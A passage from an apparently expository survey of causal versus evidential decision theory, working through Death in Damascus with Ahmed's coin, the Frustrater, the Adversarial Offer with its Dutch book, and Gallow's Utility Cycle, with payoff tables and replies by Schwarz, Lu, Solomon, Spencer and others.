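He concludes that the first two rows are counterexamples to EDT rather than CDT. This is a little generous to CDT. In the first row, CDT wins by no more than the fee. In the second, EDT permits the agent to decide firmly on Aleppo, which gets her killed, but doesn't require it. She is indifferent between the cities, and if she leaves the choice to the same unforeseeable tie-break, she also survives half the time. The table does show that CDT loses badly only if Death can predict how the agent herself settles a tie better than he can predict the coin.

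For that row, Schwarz denies that CDT recommends staying undecided. If Death can foresee how the tie will break, the agent's indecision is worth 0 rather than 5, the average value of the two cities. Aleppo and Damascus each look worth 5 to her, and the coin looks worth 5 − f. All three are better than staying undecided, so she isn't in equilibrium.

She has no other equilibrium to move to. If she leans towards one city, the other looks better. If she becomes certain that she will buy the coin, she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, and going straight to Aleppo saves her the fee. So none of her options is rational according to CDT. Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd. Suppose the merchant wants her arms instead of money. EDT would still recommend the coin if losing them lowered her payoff by less than 5. But if she is confident that she will take the coin, she can see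 that walking to Aleppo offers the same chance of survival and lets her keep her arms. Schwarz suspects that people favour the coin because they assume that one of the options must be rational and can see that going to either city isn't.

The arms make refusal look more sensible, but CDT would recommend refusing on exactly the same grounds if the price were a penny, and the penny price is what made the case seem so bad for CDT.

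Schwarz suggests that decision theory might give no recommendation here, or that it might need a further rule for choosing among states that aren't equilibria. By his measure, the best such state is a firm decision to toss the coin, which scores 5 − f, while a firm decision for either city scores 0. Under that rule the traveller would pay for the coin. But a firm decision for X scores U(X | X), the quantity used in the test for ratifiable options, which is the same sum as EDT's V(X). So whenever CDT has no equilibrium, the rule would have her choose between firm decisions exactly as EDT does. CDT would still recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where doing so is an equilibrium, but the recommendation to toss the coin would come from the evidential calculation.

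Schwarz's reply therefore seriously weakens the claim that a traveller who follows CDT can go to a city without misgivings, but it doesn't give her a causal reason to buy the coin.

Soares and Levinstein draw the opposite lesson and propose to replace CDT. In their functional decision theory, the traveller asks what would happen if her decision procedure gave a different result. She assumes that Death's forecast would change too, because he is in effect running the same procedure, so she buys the coin. Soares and Levinstein concede that nobody yet has a full account of what would follow if a fixed mathematical function had a different output.

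### Lu's reply

Lu accepts Ahmed's calculation but disputes whether buying the coin is uniquely rational. Lu first objects that the traveller needn't pay to randomise. If she can reason herself into a state that sends her to each city half the time, she can randomise for free. If she can't, she could toss the penny she would have paid the merchant. This works if Death can't foresee the result, as in the first two rows of Schwarz's table. Ahmed's case rules it out by making the merchant's coin the only device whose result Death can't foresee.

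Lu's second objection is that it makes no sense to rule this out without saying how Death makes his forecasts. If the traveller can't tell where her own deliberation will lead, it is unclear how Death could. Lu considers two explanations. Death might fit statistical models to her past behaviour, but she has never been in this position before, and meeting Death may well change where she goes on Monday. Or he might simulate her reasoning from her beliefs and desires, but that would take him only as far as the equilibrium, where her reasons no longer settle what she will do.

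Neal raises a similar doubt about a different problem, and thinks no realistic method, such as sorting people into categories, could predict the final choices of agents who seem to be randomising in their heads. Together these doubts make it unlikely that anyone will meet Ahmed's Death, but they don't make him incoherent. A tie-break that looks random to the traveller still has causes, and a simulation of her whole brain, rather than just her reasoning, might include them. Death also doesn't have to be very accurate. If he is right 60% of the time about travellers without the coin, EDT would have her pay any fee below 1, and CDT would still refuse.

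Lu's last argument compares two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper has saved 99% of the penalties he has faced, and the kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the shot at the last moment but leaves a small scar. The first goalkeeper watches the kicker's muscles and face right up to the kick. CDT recommends using the gadget against him, because it removes information he would have used. The second goalkeeper chooses his side the moment the kicker steps onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the kicker would gain nothing from the gadget against him and would still get the scar. On Lu's account, people want the traveller to buy the coin because they imagine that Death is like the first goalkeeper, when Death is actually like the second.

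This may well explain why some people want to buy the coin. But if the second goalkeeper's record holds for every kicker without a gadget, those kickers score 1% of the time, while kickers with a gadget score 50% of the time. Anyone who thought the traveller should buy the coin can say that the kicker should accept the scar. Lu concedes that followers of CDT will do badly against Ahmed's Death, and blames the situation they were put in.

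### Frustration and Delay

In the later paper, Ahmed removes the coin and the fee. One of two boxes, A and B, holds $1,000,000 and the other is empty. The agent can take A now, take B now, or take $1,000 now and choose between the boxes in five minutes.

Five minutes ago, the experimenters scanned her brain for a short-lived electrical signature that always precedes such decisions. One signature shows that she is very likely to end up with box A, whether she takes it now or later. The other shows the same for box B. They put the million in the box that the scan indicated she would not take.

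People with either signature accept the $1,000 equally often, so the scan carries no information about whether she will accept it. Accepting it doesn't change her chance of ending up with a particular box, and it can't move the million. Ahmed thinks she should obviously take the $1,000.

Let c be the chance that she ends up with the box her signature indicates, and set it at 0.99. If she takes the $1,000, she will probably go on to choose the empty box, so that option is worth 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $11,000 under CDT:

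| | Signature for A, million in B | Signature for B, million in A |
|---|---|---|
| Take A now | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Take B now | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take $1,000 and choose later | $11,000 on average | $11,000 on average |

The values of taking A now and taking B now add up to $1,000,000, so at least one of them is $500,000 or more. An agent who follows CDT therefore turns down the $1,000, and does so for any c above 0.501. Yet people who accept it average $11,000, compared with $10,000 for those who turn it down.

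CDT arrives at this by in effect treating the agent as predictable if she waits but not if she chooses now. It values taking box B now by her present credence that the million is in B, and ignores that her taking B is evidence that it isn't. But her choice in five minutes is a result of waiting rather than a present option, so CDT values it like any other future event, using all the evidence. That evidence indicates that she will pick the empty box.

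Ahmed considers the objection that CDT should recommend taking the $1,000 and then taking B. According to the objection, taking the money gives her no new information about the boxes, so if B looks better now, it will look better in five minutes. He replies that CDT would rank this combination above taking B now, but it isn't one of her current options, because she can't now make her later self take B. If she could bind herself to B while accepting the money, CDT would value that at $1,000 more than taking B now, and she would do it.

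Even at equilibrium, where the agent is equally inclined towards A and B, her inclination to take the $1,000 stays at zero, because A and B are each worth $500,000 to her and waiting is worth $11,000. In the coin case, Joyce could answer that the traveller's fee buys nothing she lacks. That answer doesn't apply here, because this agent isn't asked for a fee. If she waits, she will face gambles that are just as good by Joyce's standards as those she faces now, and she will also have the $1,000.

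Schwarz's point about indecision applies more strongly here. If the scan also covers how she breaks a tie, being undecided between taking A now and taking B now is worth only $10,000. Indecision is then not an equilibrium, and among firm decisions his extra rule would favour taking the $1,000. As with the coin, though, the rule would reach that result through EDT's calculation.

Lu's question about how the predictor knows has a partial answer here, because the scan detects a physical precursor of the final act and doesn't need to reconstruct the agent's reasoning. But Ahmed stipulates that such a precursor exists and that it stays reliable through five more minutes of thought.

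Defenders of CDT have long argued that a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem gives up a free $1,000, since taking it would make no difference to the million. Ahmed observes that the same is true of the $1,000 that CDT refuses here. Defenders also can't explain the poorer results of those who refuse it by saying that they found worse boxes, because everyone in this experiment finds one full box and one empty one. The agent is just as likely to take the empty box if she chooses now as if she waits, which weakens the objection that the money isn't free because waiting leaves the choice to a later self who will probably choose badly.

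## The Frustrater and the Adversarial Offer, 2019 to 2021: added boxes that lose money

A traveller who follows causal decision theory (CDT) turns down Ahmed's coin, but she is just as well off as if the merchant had never appeared. By the same arithmetic, adding the two risky options would harm her if she already had the safe one, because she would give it up.

### Two boxes next to an envelope

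An agent whose only option is an envelope containing $40 takes it and leaves with $40. In the Frustrater, a case Spencer and Wells published in *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2019), she can take either the envelope or one of two opaque boxes, A and B. A reliable predictor divided $100 between the boxes yesterday. If he predicted that she would take one of the boxes, he put the $100 in the other. If he predicted that she would take the envelope, he put $50 in each box.

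| | He forecast A | He forecast B | He forecast the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

In every column, the two boxes hold $100 between them. So whatever credences the agent has about the forecast:

U(A) + U(B) = $100

At least one box is therefore worth $50 or more to her, while the envelope is worth only $40. So under CDT she always prefers some box to the envelope, though which box depends on her credences.

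If the predictor is never wrong, she gets nothing. If he is right 90% of the time and his mistakes are split equally between the other two forecasts, the box she takes has a 5% chance of holding $100 and a 5% chance of holding $50, so she averages $7.50. Adding the boxes therefore costs her $32.50 on average. An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) values each box at $7.50, so she keeps the envelope and loses nothing when the boxes are added.

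The proof works only with both boxes. If the predictor offered only box A, with $50 in it if he predicted that the agent would take the envelope and nothing otherwise, CDT would recommend the box only when the agent was more than 80% confident that he had predicted the envelope. With two boxes, any evidence that one is empty is also evidence that the other is full.

The envelope holds $40 with or without the added boxes, so the agent could take it and be as well off as before. She loses money only because she follows CDT and doesn't take it. In Newcomb's problem and on the toll road, by contrast, the new option did harm by making the old ones worse.

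The loss is also hard to blame on her situation. Spencer and Wells accept that two-boxers in Newcomb's problem do worse because they choose in rooms with less money. But the room in the Frustrater always contains $140. If the predictor is right, the agent who takes a box leaves with less than the agent who takes the envelope, even though the box-taker could have had $100 from the other box and the envelope-taker could have had at most $50.

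Spencer and Wells also describe an everyday case with the same structure. A commuter can go home by ferry or by either of two highways. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but which highway is faster changes from day to day. She thinks other commuters reason as she does, so if she takes highway A, she has reason to expect it is the congested one.

### The envelope during deliberation

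Deliberation in Skyrms's sense makes things worse. Suppose the predictor always foresees what the agent finally takes. She begins certain that she will take the envelope, since it was her only option until now. So she expects $50 in each box, and both boxes look better. Let e be her inclination to take the envelope, and divide the rest equally between the boxes. Each box is then worth $50 to her whatever e is, and the average of the three options, weighted by her inclinations, is 50 − 10e. Nash's rule with the pace constant k set to 20 gives:

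| Step | Inclination to take the envelope (e) | Average value by her own reckoning | What she would collect on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $40 | $40 |
| 1 | 0.5 | $45 | $20 |
| 2 | 0.333 | $46.67 | $13.33 |
| 3 | 0.25 | $47.50 | $10 |
| 9 | 0.1 | $49 | $4 |
| Limit | 0 | $50 | $0 |

The last column shows what she would collect if she stopped at that step and acted with probabilities equal to her inclinations. Her prospects seem to improve with every step, while this amount falls towards zero. The two columns differ because she values each box as if its contents had nothing to do with whether she takes it.

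### Is it only a dislike of risk?

Unlike the envelope, a box is a gamble, so people may favour the envelope because they dislike risk. Solomon argues that this explains the intuition, and that a risk-averse version of CDT can recommend the envelope. This version uses a formula from the philosopher Lara Buchak. The formula starts with an option's worst payoff and adds the increase to each successively better payoff, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that better payoff. The result is ordinary expected value if r(p) = p, but an agent with r(p) = p² gives less weight to the better payoffs.

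Suppose this second agent has a credence of 0.5 that the predictor forecast the envelope and 0.25 for each box. Box A pays at least $50 with probability 0.75 and $100 with probability 0.25, so:

value of A = 0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50 = $31.25

Box B has the same value, and she takes the envelope.

But her preference for the envelope weakens as she becomes more confident that she will take it, because she then expects $50 in either box. Her deliberation ends when all three options are worth $40 to her. Solomon calculates that, with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, she is then about 85% inclined to take the envelope and 7% inclined to take each box. If she acts with those probabilities, she averages about $35.20. So risk aversion recovers most of the $32.50, but she is still nearly $5 worse off than she would be without the boxes.

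The reply also depends on how much is in the envelope. If it holds $10, an agent with r(p) = p² always values at least one box at $25 or more, so she takes a box and averages $7.50. Anyone who objected to leaving $40 behind because box-takers average less should also object to leaving $10 behind. Solomon answers that the only argument for taking the envelope regardless of one's attitude to risk is that box-takers do worse on average, and that causal decision theorists already reject such arguments. This is a fair defence of CDT, but it means that risk aversion explains only part of the intuition.

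Solomon also offers a reply for causal decision theorists who think risk aversion is irrational once the payoffs measure everything the agent cares about. They can treat the preference for the envelope as a common mistake. This explains the intuition, but their agent still takes a box and so still incurs the loss.

### Two rooms

The agent would also pay to avoid being offered the boxes. In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer gives her a choice between two rooms. She gets $35 in the first and faces the Frustrater problem, including the $40 envelope, in the second. The predictor has already forecast what she would take if she entered the second room.

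Under CDT, she evaluates her later choice using all the evidence, as Ahmed's agent did when able to take $1,000 and choose a box later. She knows she would take a box in the second room and it would probably be empty. If the predictor is almost never wrong, the second room is worth almost nothing to her, so she enters the first and gives up a guaranteed $5.

Spencer argues that no rational agent would do this. His principle is that if a rational agent knows that some option in one choice pays a given sum, she always prefers that choice to one that can only give her less. He bases this principle on the idea that a rational agent never strictly prefers to have fewer options. The cashier's wish for a safe he couldn't open is no objection here, because his extra option made a robbery more likely, whereas the envelope in the second room holds $40 whatever the predictor has done.

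According to Spencer, the agent's mistake is being disposed to take a box at all, not entering the first room. If she is going to take a box in the second room, $35 is the better choice.

Solomon replies that a risk-averse agent enters the second room because she expects to take the envelope. The reply works if she is certain to take it, but fails if Solomon's figures for the end of deliberation are her probabilities of acting. She then has about a 13% chance of leaving the second room with nothing. With r(p) = p², the room is worth about $30 to her, so she goes to the first room instead.

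### Two boxes for a dollar each

In the Frustrater, a CDT agent still leaves with whatever is in her box. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a case in which she pays somebody else. A buyer begins with nothing to buy, so she neither gains nor loses. A seller then offers her two boxes at $1 each. She may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday he put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not buy, and both of them believe that his predictions are right 75% of the time. They call this the Adversarial Offer. After subtracting the price, her payoffs are:

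| | He forecast box 1 | He forecast box 2 | He forecast no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's credences in the three forecasts. They add up to 1. Under CDT:

1. Box 1 holds money unless the seller forecast that she would buy it, so her credence that it holds money is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 it is p₀ + p₁.
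2. These two credences add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1.
3. At least one of them is therefore ½ or more.
4. That box is worth at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 to her, and buying nothing is worth $0.

So she buys a box. But if she buys box 1, there is a 75% chance that the seller foresaw it and left it empty:

average payoff from buying = 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

The same holds for box 2. EDT uses this second calculation and recommends buying nothing.

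As soon as the buyer has paid her dollar, she knows which box she chose, so she agrees with the second calculation and values the box at 75 cents.

A causal decision theorist who does badly in Newcomb's problem can say that the predictor rewards irrationality. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that a predictor could make any theory do badly by paying people who follow a different one. But the buyer in their Adversarial Offer would lose nothing by declining, and CDT still recommends that she buy. The seller makes an average of 25 cents from her, so people have a reason to make this offer to agents who follow CDT, whereas nobody profits by handing out a million dollars in Newcomb's problem.

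### How well the seller must predict

With $3 in the boxes, the seller profits on average only if he is right more than two thirds of the time. He needs much less accuracy if he puts in less money. If he predicts her choice correctly with probability ½ + ε, for any ε above zero, he can put in any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). For example, if he is right 55% of the time, he can put in $2.10. At least one box then looks to her worth at least 5 cents more than its price, but she loses 5.5 cents on average.

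A defender of CDT might object that nobody could predict the buyer even that well. Oesterheld and Conitzer point to rock-paper-scissors, where people fall into patterns even though they want to be unpredictable. One online program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. This is decent evidence that a small edge is possible against people who play repeatedly, but weaker evidence about a buyer who faces the offer once. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that the seller could perfectly predict a deterministic computer program if he knew its source code.

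### A coin, and a seller who watches for it

The loss disappears if the buyer chooses between the boxes by tossing a coin the seller can't predict. Unless he forecast no purchase, exactly one box holds $3. She picks it half the time, so she gains 50 cents on average. In the Frustrater, tossing a coin to choose between the boxes pays $50 on average whatever the forecast, $10 more than the envelope. So an agent of either kind can do better with the added boxes than without them if a coin is available.

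But CDT never requires her to use the coin. Like the merchant's coin, it can at best tie with the options it chooses between. A buyer who breaks ties alphabetically also follows CDT, and she loses her money if the seller knows she does this. The seller can also prevent a simple tie by adding a cent to one box.

The seller may punish randomising as well. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider two ways of doing so, with different results:

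- He leaves both boxes empty if he forecasts that she will toss a coin. She may then suspect that both are empty and buy nothing, so he makes no money from her.
- He fills the boxes as usual, but takes the money out if he sees her toss a coin. Tossing now causes her to lose the dollar, so CDT rejects it. She is back to choosing a box directly, and at least one of them still looks worth 50 cents.

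The second seller must see how she makes up her mind as well as predict her choice. This is easy if she takes a coin out of her pocket and hard if she randomises in her head. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this is no less realistic than predicting her choice. Spencer and Wells assume that the agent can't randomise, or that the Frustrater would detect it and punish her severely.

So randomising removes the loss only when the buyer has a suitable coin, happens to use it, and meets a seller who lets her.

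### Caution about the boxes

Risk aversion helps this buyer less than it helps the agent with the envelope. With r(p) = p², a box that holds money with probability ½ is worth −$1 + ¼ × $3 = −$0.25 to her, so at first she prefers to buy nothing. But that preference is evidence that the seller predicted she would buy nothing and therefore filled both boxes. If he is equally likely to make either of the other two forecasts when he errs, she ends her deliberation only about 5% inclined to buy nothing, and she loses almost as much as before.

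Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a different kind of caution that works better, which is to rank each option by its lowest expected value. Zollman describes this rule for agents with a range of credences. A buyer who follows it buys nothing whenever her range of credences that a box holds money extends below one third for both boxes. For example, if the range runs from 0.25 to 0.75, each box is worth −25 cents at worst, while buying nothing is worth zero. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that pays $1,000 more at every credence. The rule prevents the loss only if her range of credences about the forecast stays wide. Her own leaning is evidence about the forecast, and could narrow the range enough to make one of the boxes look profitable again.

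### Twenty cents to cancel the offer

So far, the buyer loses money only on average, and the two theories disagree about which average matters. A sure loss would avoid that dispute. Philosophers call a set of deals a "Dutch book" if an agent accepts them one by one and together they are certain to cost her money.

Demski, in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, constructs a Dutch book from Death in Damascus. While the traveller is choosing a city, she can pay 1 for a bet that returns 3 if she survives. At the deliberational equilibrium, she gives herself a 50% chance of survival, so the bet looks worth a net 0.5. Once she has chosen, she thinks that Death is almost certainly in the same city, so she accepts 0.5 in exchange for a promise to pay 3 if she survives. The two payouts of 3 cancel, and she loses 0.5 whether she lives or dies. Foreseeing the second deal doesn't stop her from making the first bet,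 since Demski offers her the second deal whether or not she makes it. A commenter suggested that CDT might never reach a decision, because each time the traveller is about to act, she has new evidence against acting.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's version needs no side bets. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday, and the buyer is offered the two boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, he offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if she pays him 20 cents. He hasn't tried to predict whether she will accept, and she cannot commit on Monday to what she will do on Tuesday.

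She knows that she will buy a box on Tuesday if the sale goes ahead. On Monday that purchase is a future event, so CDT values it at −25 cents, just as an onlooker would. Losing 20 cents is better, so she pays. She has lost 20 cents for certain, although she could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

| What the seller offers | Result for a buyer who follows CDT | Result for a buyer who follows EDT |
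|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Two boxes on Tuesday | Loses $0.25 on average | $0 |
| Two boxes on Tuesday, and a way out on Monday | Loses $0.20 for certain | $0 |

The way out saves her 5 cents on average. The harmful options are the boxes, which she pays on Monday to avoid. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that someone who followed EDT on Monday would also pay the 20 cents if she knew that she would follow CDT on Tuesday.

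They placed the extra choice before the sale because a buyer who could instead return the box afterwards for a small fee might foresee doing so and not buy it.

CDT's advice also changes over time in Newcomb's problem, where it recommends committing to one box before the forecast but taking both afterwards, because the agent can influence the forecast only before it is made. EDT's advice changes in a similar way if both boxes are transparent, because looking inside gives the agent new evidence. Here, by contrast, the prediction was already in place on Sunday, so the buyer can't influence it on either Monday or Tuesday, and she learns nothing new about it between the two days. The only difference is that the purchase is a future choice on Monday and a present one on Tuesday.

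One could revise CDT so that she follows the plan she would have chosen on Monday. This avoids the Dutch book, because paying 20 cents to opt out is a worse plan than buying nothing. But CDT still ranks some plan to buy a box above buying nothing, so she would still be exploited. She would buy the box and lose 25 cents on average instead of 20 for certain.

### Nothing here is ratifiable

Perhaps the buyer should buy a box only if that choice is ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once she supposes she has made it. Neither purchase is ratifiable. If she supposes that she will buy box 1, box 2 has at least a 75% chance of holding $3. Box 2 is then worth at least $1.25 after subtracting its price, and box 1 is worth −$0.25.

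The rule would keep her from losing money if it ruled out only buying a box, but buying nothing fails the same test. If she supposes that she will buy nothing, each box has at least a 75% chance of being full. So the rule gives her no reason to prefer declining. The envelope in the Frustrater fails the test in the same way.

Some theorists let the agent choose an unratifiable option when no option is ratifiable. Her choice then depends on how they rank those options. If they use EDT's values, she buys nothing and takes the envelope, and so avoids the loss. If they use CDT's values, she buys a box and still loses.

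Spencer and Wells object to both versions because each ranks any ratifiable option above every unratifiable one, however little it pays. In a case they take from Skyrms, this ranking makes an added option harmful, as with Homs. Two shells, K and L, hold money according to a prediction. If the predictor foresaw K, there is $9 under K and $10 under L. If he foresaw L, the amounts are swapped. Neither choice is ratifiable, but an agent facing an infallible predictor gets $9 from either. A third shell, J, is then added. If the predictor foresaw J, there is $1 under J and nothing under K or L. Otherwise, J is empty. J is the only ratifiable option, so an agent who follows the rule chooses it and gets $1 instead of $9.

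### Schwarz on the undecided buyer

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT, properly understood, tells the buyer to buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer let her use the credences she had before she started deliberating, but Schwarz thinks an option must have the highest expected value when she chooses it. By then she knows which box she is about to buy, so the other one looks better. She can't rationally settle on buying nothing either, so Schwarz thinks she should stay undecided.

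As with Ahmed's coin, the result depends on whether the predictor can foresee how her indecision will end. If the seller can't, he has no particular reason to leave the box she picks empty, and she makes a profit. She does better than a buyer who follows EDT and walks away, and she has no reason to pay 20 cents on Monday, so Schwarz's reply removes the loss. But this assumption departs from the original case, in which the seller predicts her purchase correctly 75% of the time. If that figure holds however she comes to make the purchase, remaining undecided doesn't help her.

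If the seller can foresee how her indecision will end, the problem again has no equilibrium. Schwarz suggests that either declining is still intuitively better than buying, or rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options. He thinks it may be reasonable for her to pay the 20 cents if she expects to buy a box on Tuesday anyway. On this view, she loses money by doing something CDT never approved, so the loss doesn't count against the theory.

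As in the coin case, Schwarz's reply doesn't give a causal reason to avoid the loss, so the judgement that declining is better has to come from outside CDT. If there is instead no rational verdict on the choice, the buyer who loses her dollar has done nothing wrong, but she also hasn't received any advice that would have prevented the loss.

### Values that the agent can stably know

Spencer and Wells think that agents should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater. CDT recommends only the first and EDT only the second. Their solution is that CDT's values should guide an agent only if there is some option that she can know to be the best by those values, and could still know to be the best after supposing that she will take it. They call this condition stable access.

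An agent in Newcomb's problem has stable access, because taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever she supposes about her choice. In the Frustrater, she may know that box A has the highest causal value, but she loses that knowledge once she supposes that she will take it. So CDT's values are irrelevant there, and she should use the most causally detailed measure of value to which she has stable access. When the forecast is the only unknown, this means she makes the same calculation as EDT and takes the envelope. By the same reasoning, the buyer in the Adversarial Offer would buy nothing. So this reply avoids both losses without a coin or a special attitude to risk.

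Unlike a rule that puts ratifiable options first, it doesn't treat stability as a merit of an option. In the shells case, CDT's values guide the agent to J only if she is already confident she will take it, and otherwise give her no guidance.

Spencer and Wells accept a surprising consequence. Suppose an agent must press a white or a black button with her left hand, and gets whatever is in the box of that colour. A predictor has put $100 in the box he expected her not to choose and left the other empty. He is right only half the time about left-handed presses, so she averages $50. Now suppose she may use either hand, and a right-handed press earns her an extra $5. The predictor is right 90% of the time about right-handed presses, so these average $10 + $5 = $15.

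Pressing either button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing the same button with the left, wherever the money is. So an agent who follows CDT uses her right hand, and the new options cost her $35. Spencer and Wells say that she should use her left, although this means choosing a strictly dominated option. The room contains $105 whichever hand she uses, so she can't attribute her loss to having less money available. Spencer and Wells still endorse two-boxing, but they have to give up the general principle that most two-boxers use to defend it.

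In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer show how hard it is to keep both recommendations. Gallow's theory, described earlier, says that an agent should want good news about how much her choice is improving things. It favours the envelope when the boxes share $100, but it favours a box when they share $200, even though an agent who takes a box gets nothing if the predictor is infallible. In the $200 case, an agent who took the envelope would think she had given up $60, while one who took a box would think she had given up only $40.

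Spencer's own later theory, based on stable access, has a different problem. Suppose an agent can take a $40 envelope for free or pay $20 for it, and a predictor has added $40 to the envelope if he forecast that she would pay. This is a small version of Newcomb's problem. Under the theory, she should take the envelope for free, and if the predictor is never wrong, she gets $40. Now suppose she is also offered two boxes that share $200 in the frustrating way, with $40 more in each if he forecast that she would pay for the envelope. She no longer has stable access to CDT's values, because those values are higher for whichever box she isn't about to take. The theory then uses EDT's calculation instead, so she should pay the $20.

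She leaves with $60, which is $20 more than she would have without the added boxes, although she takes neither of them. But paying still can't change what is in the envelope, so a two-boxer should find it equally pointless with or without the boxes.

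## Utility Cycle and Newcomb Insurance, 2021: larger menus and combined choices

In Borchert and Spencer's last case, two boxes that the agent never takes determine whether she should pay for an envelope. Many decision theorists would object to this because they accept the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an irrelevant option to a menu can't make a forbidden choice permissible. In the usual illustration, a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, a diner who can have steak or chicken asks for steak. When the waiter mentions that there is also fish, the diner switches to chicken.

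In 2021 Gallow published a case called Utility Cycle, in which causal decision theory (CDT) seems to make an agent choose like this diner. The agent can also lose money by choosing this way.

### Three boxes in a circle

The agent must take one of three boxes, A, B or C. If the predictor forecast A, he put $100 in B and a demand for $100 in C, and left A empty. If he forecast B, he put the $100 in C and the demand in A, and left B empty. If he forecast C, he put the $100 in A and the demand in B, and left C empty.

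| | He forecast A | He forecast B | He forecast C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Take C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

These are the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors for $100 a round, against an opponent who usually makes the same choice as you. Whichever box the agent takes, there is an 80% chance that the predictor forecast that box and a 10% chance that it forecast each of the other two. Every box is therefore worth $0 on average, so evidential decision theory (EDT) is indifferent between them.

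For CDT, let a, b and c be her inclinations towards the three boxes. Her credence that he forecast A is 0.8a + 0.1b + 0.1c, which equals 0.1 + 0.7a because the inclinations add up to 1. The credences for B and C have the same form, so:

U(A) = 100(0.1 + 0.7c) − 100(0.1 + 0.7b) = 70(c − b)

U(B) = 70(a − c)

U(C) = 70(b − a)

If C is off the menu, she can't choose it, so c = 0 and b = 1 − a, although there is still a 10% chance that the predictor wrongly forecast C. Then U(A) = 70a − 70 and U(B) = 70a. B is worth $70 more than A whatever she is inclined to do, so CDT requires B. By the same calculation, CDT requires C when the menu is B and C, and A when it is A and C.

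When all three boxes are on offer, CDT presumably permits at least one. But for each box, there is a two-box menu on which CDT forbids it. If CDT permits A, for example, then adding C to the menu of A and B makes A permissible when it was forbidden before.

The only part of CDT the argument needs is the rule that, if one of two options would have the higher causal value whichever the agent chose, she should choose that one. Gallow calls this rule Minimal CDT and accepts it, although he rejects orthodox CDT.

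The third box changes how A and B rank. With all three available, U(B) − U(A) = 70(1 − 3c), so B beats A only when c, her inclination towards C, is below one third. Similarly, someone who may play only rock or paper, against an opponent likely to do the same, should play paper, but rock becomes reasonable once scissors are allowed.

Adding C leaves the agent's average payoff at $0, but she loses money when somebody charges her for moving between the boxes.

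### Sixty dollars to switch

Suppose an assistant collects the box for her, and the forecasts are about which box the assistant finally takes. She asks for A. The assistant offers to take B instead for $60, and says that C is no longer available. If a is now her inclination to stay with A:

U(stay with A) = 70a − 70

U(pay and switch to B) = 70a − 60

Switching is better by $10 at every value of a, so she pays. She then has an 80% chance of finding nothing in the box, a 10% chance of $100 and a 10% chance of a bill for $100. These outcomes average out to zero, so on average she loses the $60 she paid.

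If she had asked for B first, the assistant would have offered her C for $60, and if she had asked for C, he would have offered her A. Knowing this in advance doesn't help, because whichever box she asks for, she will follow CDT and pay to switch to the next one. The offer to switch is the harmful option. It costs a CDT agent $60 on average and an EDT agent nothing, because the EDT agent turns it down.

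A CDT agent will also pay to have the same boxes presented in a different order:

| What she is offered | What she will take if she refuses the first box | What she takes |
|---|---|---|
| A, or else a choice between B and C | C | A, because CDT ranks it above C |
| B, or else a choice between A and C | A | B, because CDT ranks it above A |

If she can have the first arrangement free or the second for $60, she is in effect choosing between A for free and B for $60. This is the same choice the assistant offered her, and she again pays. But she could have declined to pay, refused A and then taken B, and been $60 better off whatever the predictor had forecast.

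This conflicts with another principle, which Gallow calls normal-form extensive-form equivalence. Under this principle, an agent who is permitted to pass over an option on the full menu is also permitted to refuse it when refusing leads to a choice among the rest, provided she stays rational, keeps the same desires and learns nothing unexpected. She can take only one box, so on the full menu she is permitted to pass over at least one of A and B. Yet CDT requires her to take A when A is offered first and B when B is offered first.

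Causal decision theorists usually excuse two-boxers' lower winnings by saying that there was less money for them to find. Gallow concedes that this excuse isn't available here. Someone indifferent between A and B would never pay to switch, and so would do better in the same environment.

### Is the third box irrelevant?

The philosophers Ralph Wedgwood and David James Barnett give up the independence principle. One could also say that no choice among the three boxes is permissible, as Harper said about similar cases in 1986. Gallow keeps the principle and denies that C is irrelevant.

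His model is a dinner at your boss's house. If she offers soda or beer, you ask for soda because you don't want to look like a drunkard. If she offers soda, beer or whiskey, you ask for beer so that you look neither strait-laced nor like a drunkard. You aren't being inconsistent, because adding whiskey changes what asking for beer signals to her. The choice between soda and beer is therefore not simply part of the choice among all three drinks.

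The boxes are different, because adding C changes neither what A pays under any forecast nor how probable each forecast is, given that the agent takes A. Gallow therefore adds a further condition that the smaller decision is a true part of the larger one only if the new option doesn't create a cycle of pairwise preferences with the old ones. CDT prefers B in a choice between A and B, but C is preferable to B and A is preferable to C, so adding C creates a cycle. Gallow thinks the preferences for A over C and C over B give the agent some reason to prefer A to B, so C is relevant.

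More simply, C matters because an agent who might take it should think it more likely that the predictor forecast C, in which case A is the best box. If she is equally inclined towards all three boxes, her credence that he forecast C rises from 10% to one third. Ignoring this change repeats the mistake in the original argument for longer menus, which assumed that adding an option doesn't change the probabilities of the states.

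Gallow rejects this explanation. The agent's credences about the forecast shift as she deliberates, so if they helped determine which decision she faced, she could leave one decision and enter another just by thinking. He finds that hard to make sense of. Relying on her inclinations towards the options would be worse, because any new option she might take would count as relevant and the principle would never apply.

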